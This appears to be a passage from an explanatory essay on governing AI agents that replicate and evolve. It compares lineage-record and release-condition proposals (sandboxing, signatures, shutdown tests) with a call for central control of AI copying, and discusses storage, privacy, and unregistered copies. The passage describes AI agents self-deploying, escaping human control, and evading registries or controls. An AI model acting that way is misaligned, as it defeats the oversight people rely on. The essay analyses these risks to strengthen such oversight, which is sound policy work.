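The lineage records they propose would extend beyond prompts and memories to adapters, reward models (which score a model's outputs during training) and deployment settings. Rana and Singh then list conditions for release:

- Agents can't acquire cloud computing or deploy themselves without supervision.
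- Every variant carries a digital signature, and someone can revoke it.
- Agents run in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what they can affect.
- An independent system logs high-risk uses of tools.
- The agent passes shutdown tests, set in advance, that check whether it still accepts correction in unfamiliar situations.

These conditions mainly target systems that could escape human control. Because a person makes every copy, the insurance firm could meet all of them and still spread the false warning about prices. The lineage records would be more useful in that case, because they would show an auditor that prompts with the warning leave more descendants.

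Rana and Singh ask for measurable thresholds, but most of their conditions are yes-or-no rules. They don't explain how much variation or selection is too much, or how to combine the five properties into one decision. Regulators would need to test such rules on systems in which researchers have already measured evolution, such as the simulated markets.

### Central control of reproduction

Müller and colleagues go further by calling for absolute central control over the reproduction of AI systems. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, they focus on reproduction rather than intelligence because a simple organism can harm a much more capable one. The rabies virus, for example, manipulates the mammals it infects.

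The two proposals are compatible, and Rana and Singh present theirs as a way to act on the warning by Müller and colleagues. But the proposals would not work equally well if only some developers complied. Lineage records from half of all developers would still show what happened in that half, whereas central control of half of all copying would leave the rest free to evolve. By Müller and colleagues' argument, imperfect control also favours whatever can evade it.

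Complete control would also be far more intrusive. Anyone with a suitable computer can copy a model file, so enforcing the rule would mean monitoring private machines as well as AI companies. Müller and colleagues' precautionary argument is a reason to accept heavy burdens, but it doesn't make complete control achievable.

### Cost, privacy and unregistered copies

Records of prompts would need little storage. If the insurance firm replaced twenty agents every minute, it would create about 10.5 million prompts a year. At two kilobytes each, they would take up 21 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. Weights are much larger. At two bytes per weight, a model with 8 billion weights takes up about 16 gigabytes, so a thousand full versions would take up about 16,000 gigabytes. Developers could save space by storing only small sets of added weights, or by keeping full copies of only a sample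 of versions.

Memories raise a harder problem because they can contain personal information. An insurance agent's notes might describe a customer's illness, and a permanent record would preserve those details long after the firm needed them. The firm could instead store a fingerprint, a short code computed from the file. A matching fingerprint would confirm that two agents had the same memory without revealing its contents. But if the firm deleted the memory, nobody could check whether it had contained a harmful instruction. Changing a single character also produces a completely different fingerprint, so the firm would still have to record which memory came from which.

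One compromise is to keep the ancestry permanently and the contents for a limited time, with access only for auditors. The contents would have to be kept for longer than it usually takes to discover a problem. In the Medicare case, OpenAI took about eight weeks to discover the breach, so a firm that deleted its logs after 30 days would have lost the evidence.

No registry can record copies that people hide from it. Signatures would help on platforms that refuse to run unsigned agents, but not on private machines. Suppose 1 percent of agents are unregistered, and avoiding the rules lets them multiply 5 percent faster each month. After about eight years, they would make up half the population, even if every entry in the registry were correct. Computing providers could help reveal how many agents are unregistered by comparing the number they run with the number registered, but they couldn't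 count agents on other people's computers.
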